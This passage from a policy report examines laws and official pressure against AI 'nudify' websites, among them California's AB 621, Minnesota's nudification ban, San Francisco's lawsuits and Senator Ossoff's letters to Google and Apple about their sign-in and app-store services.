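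The broad reading still seems stronger. A service can enable a business without being essential to it, and operators can replace almost every service they use. If the law excluded replaceable services, it would hardly cover web hosts or payment processors either, though they are its most obvious targets.

AB 621 doesn't override Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Google could cite Section 230 as a defence, but the defence looks weak because Google's login service doesn't publish the images. A court would have to decide whether it applies.

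Even on the broad reading, AB 621 doesn't require providers to search for nudify websites. They can wait for a notice, and victims often can't send one. Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, said the images carry no identifying marks that lead back to a website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Seven of the 20 websites studied by Gibson and colleagues did watermark their images, but those seven also sold the option to remove the watermarks.

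Prosecutors are better placed to use the law, because they can investigate the most popular websites and send a provider a list. But each notice has to name the website, so an operator who returns under a new name may gain another 30 days.

A court can extend the deadline to protect a police investigation. An extension could be useful with sign-in, because a provider's records may help identify the operator or the customers, and customers become harder to trace once they switch to throwaway email addresses.

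### Laws aimed at operators and platforms

Most American state laws on these images target the people who make, request or share them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* counts 63 such laws in 44 states. Only five explicitly target platforms that distribute the images or technology that creates them, and none of the five is aimed at login services. The count of five is incomplete because it omits AB 621, a broader law.

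Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours of a report. This duty doesn't help against a sign-in provider, which has no image to remove.

Minnesota has gone further against the websites themselves. Since August 1, 2026, its *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* has barred anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app "or other service" from letting people use it to nudify an image. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill. The state can seek up to $500,000 from an operator for each unlawful access, download or use.

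The ban applies to the owner of the service that people use to make the image. Sign-in only logs them in, so the words "or other service" do not seem to cover it. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary from the state legislature's research office, describes the ban in terms of websites, apps and software that people use to nudify images.

Minnesota also bans advertising or promoting such a website. A prosecutor could argue that a trusted company's logo promotes the website it appears on. The argument is weak, because the operator puts the logo there and the button is there to log people in.

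Large penalties also have little effect if a state can't find or reach the operator. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind nudify websites, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One of the busiest websites had company registrations in England and Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law.

Since July 2025, Britain has required websites that host pornography to check visitors' ages, but the Institute found such checks on only two of the 163 nudify websites it could reach from Britain. Some of the 163 are general image editors that may fall outside the rule, but this can hardly explain such a low figure. Recent British laws also target people who create or share intimate images without consent, but the Institute still sees gaps, including limited oversight of app stores and payment systems.

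These enforcement problems are a good reason to place duties on providers as well as operators. Google and Apple have known addresses, staff who can respond to a notice and enough money to pay a penalty.

### Pressure from officials

In August 2024, San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify websites that had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and argued that the websites broke laws on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography.

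In June 2025 the city attorney announced that his office had shut down ten websites. By February 2026 he had sued the operators of 22 nudify services (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Ten closures are an achievement, and there is no evidence that the removals by Apple and Discord closed any websites. But the first ten closures took about ten months, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found 181 websites in March 2026.

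Officials and civil society groups have also put pressure on the large technology companies, mostly over services other than sign-in. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment companies, asking the payment companies, including Google Pay and Apple Pay, to actively look for sellers of deepfake tools and refuse them service. In May 2026, 55 civil society groups urged state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over their app stores, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group in the coalition.

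On July 17, 2026, Chiu demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 apps from their stores. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports that he gave the companies 28 days to remove them and cut ties with the developers. According to the technology news site TechSpot, he accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps, processing payments and keeping a share of the money.

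This accusation would be harder to make about sign-in, because Google and Apple don't take a share of what customers spend on a website after logging in. But if the companies cut all ties with a developer, they would also have to end any sign-in registration.

Pressure on the app stores appears to have had some effect. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. The apps that Chiu listed in July were advertised mainly as face-swapping tools, so searches for nudify apps may well have missed them.

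In a letter of April 1, 2026, US Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Google how many nudify apps using its sign-in system it had found through its own processes, how many it had acted against, and what it had done (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff, 2026). His letter to Apple (2026) contains the same questions. He asked X (2026) more generally about nudify apps that use its services.

Honest answers would help settle whether the companies look for these websites or wait for reporters to find them. Ossoff requested replies by May 1, but no answers seem to have been published. The letters set no penalty for failing to reply.

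Ossoff also contacted Meta and Amazon, according to his office's *Sen. Ossoff Pressing Big Tech Over Sexual Exploitation of Children Online*. Discord, whose sign-in button Wired counted on 13 of the 16 websites, was not among the five companies he contacted.
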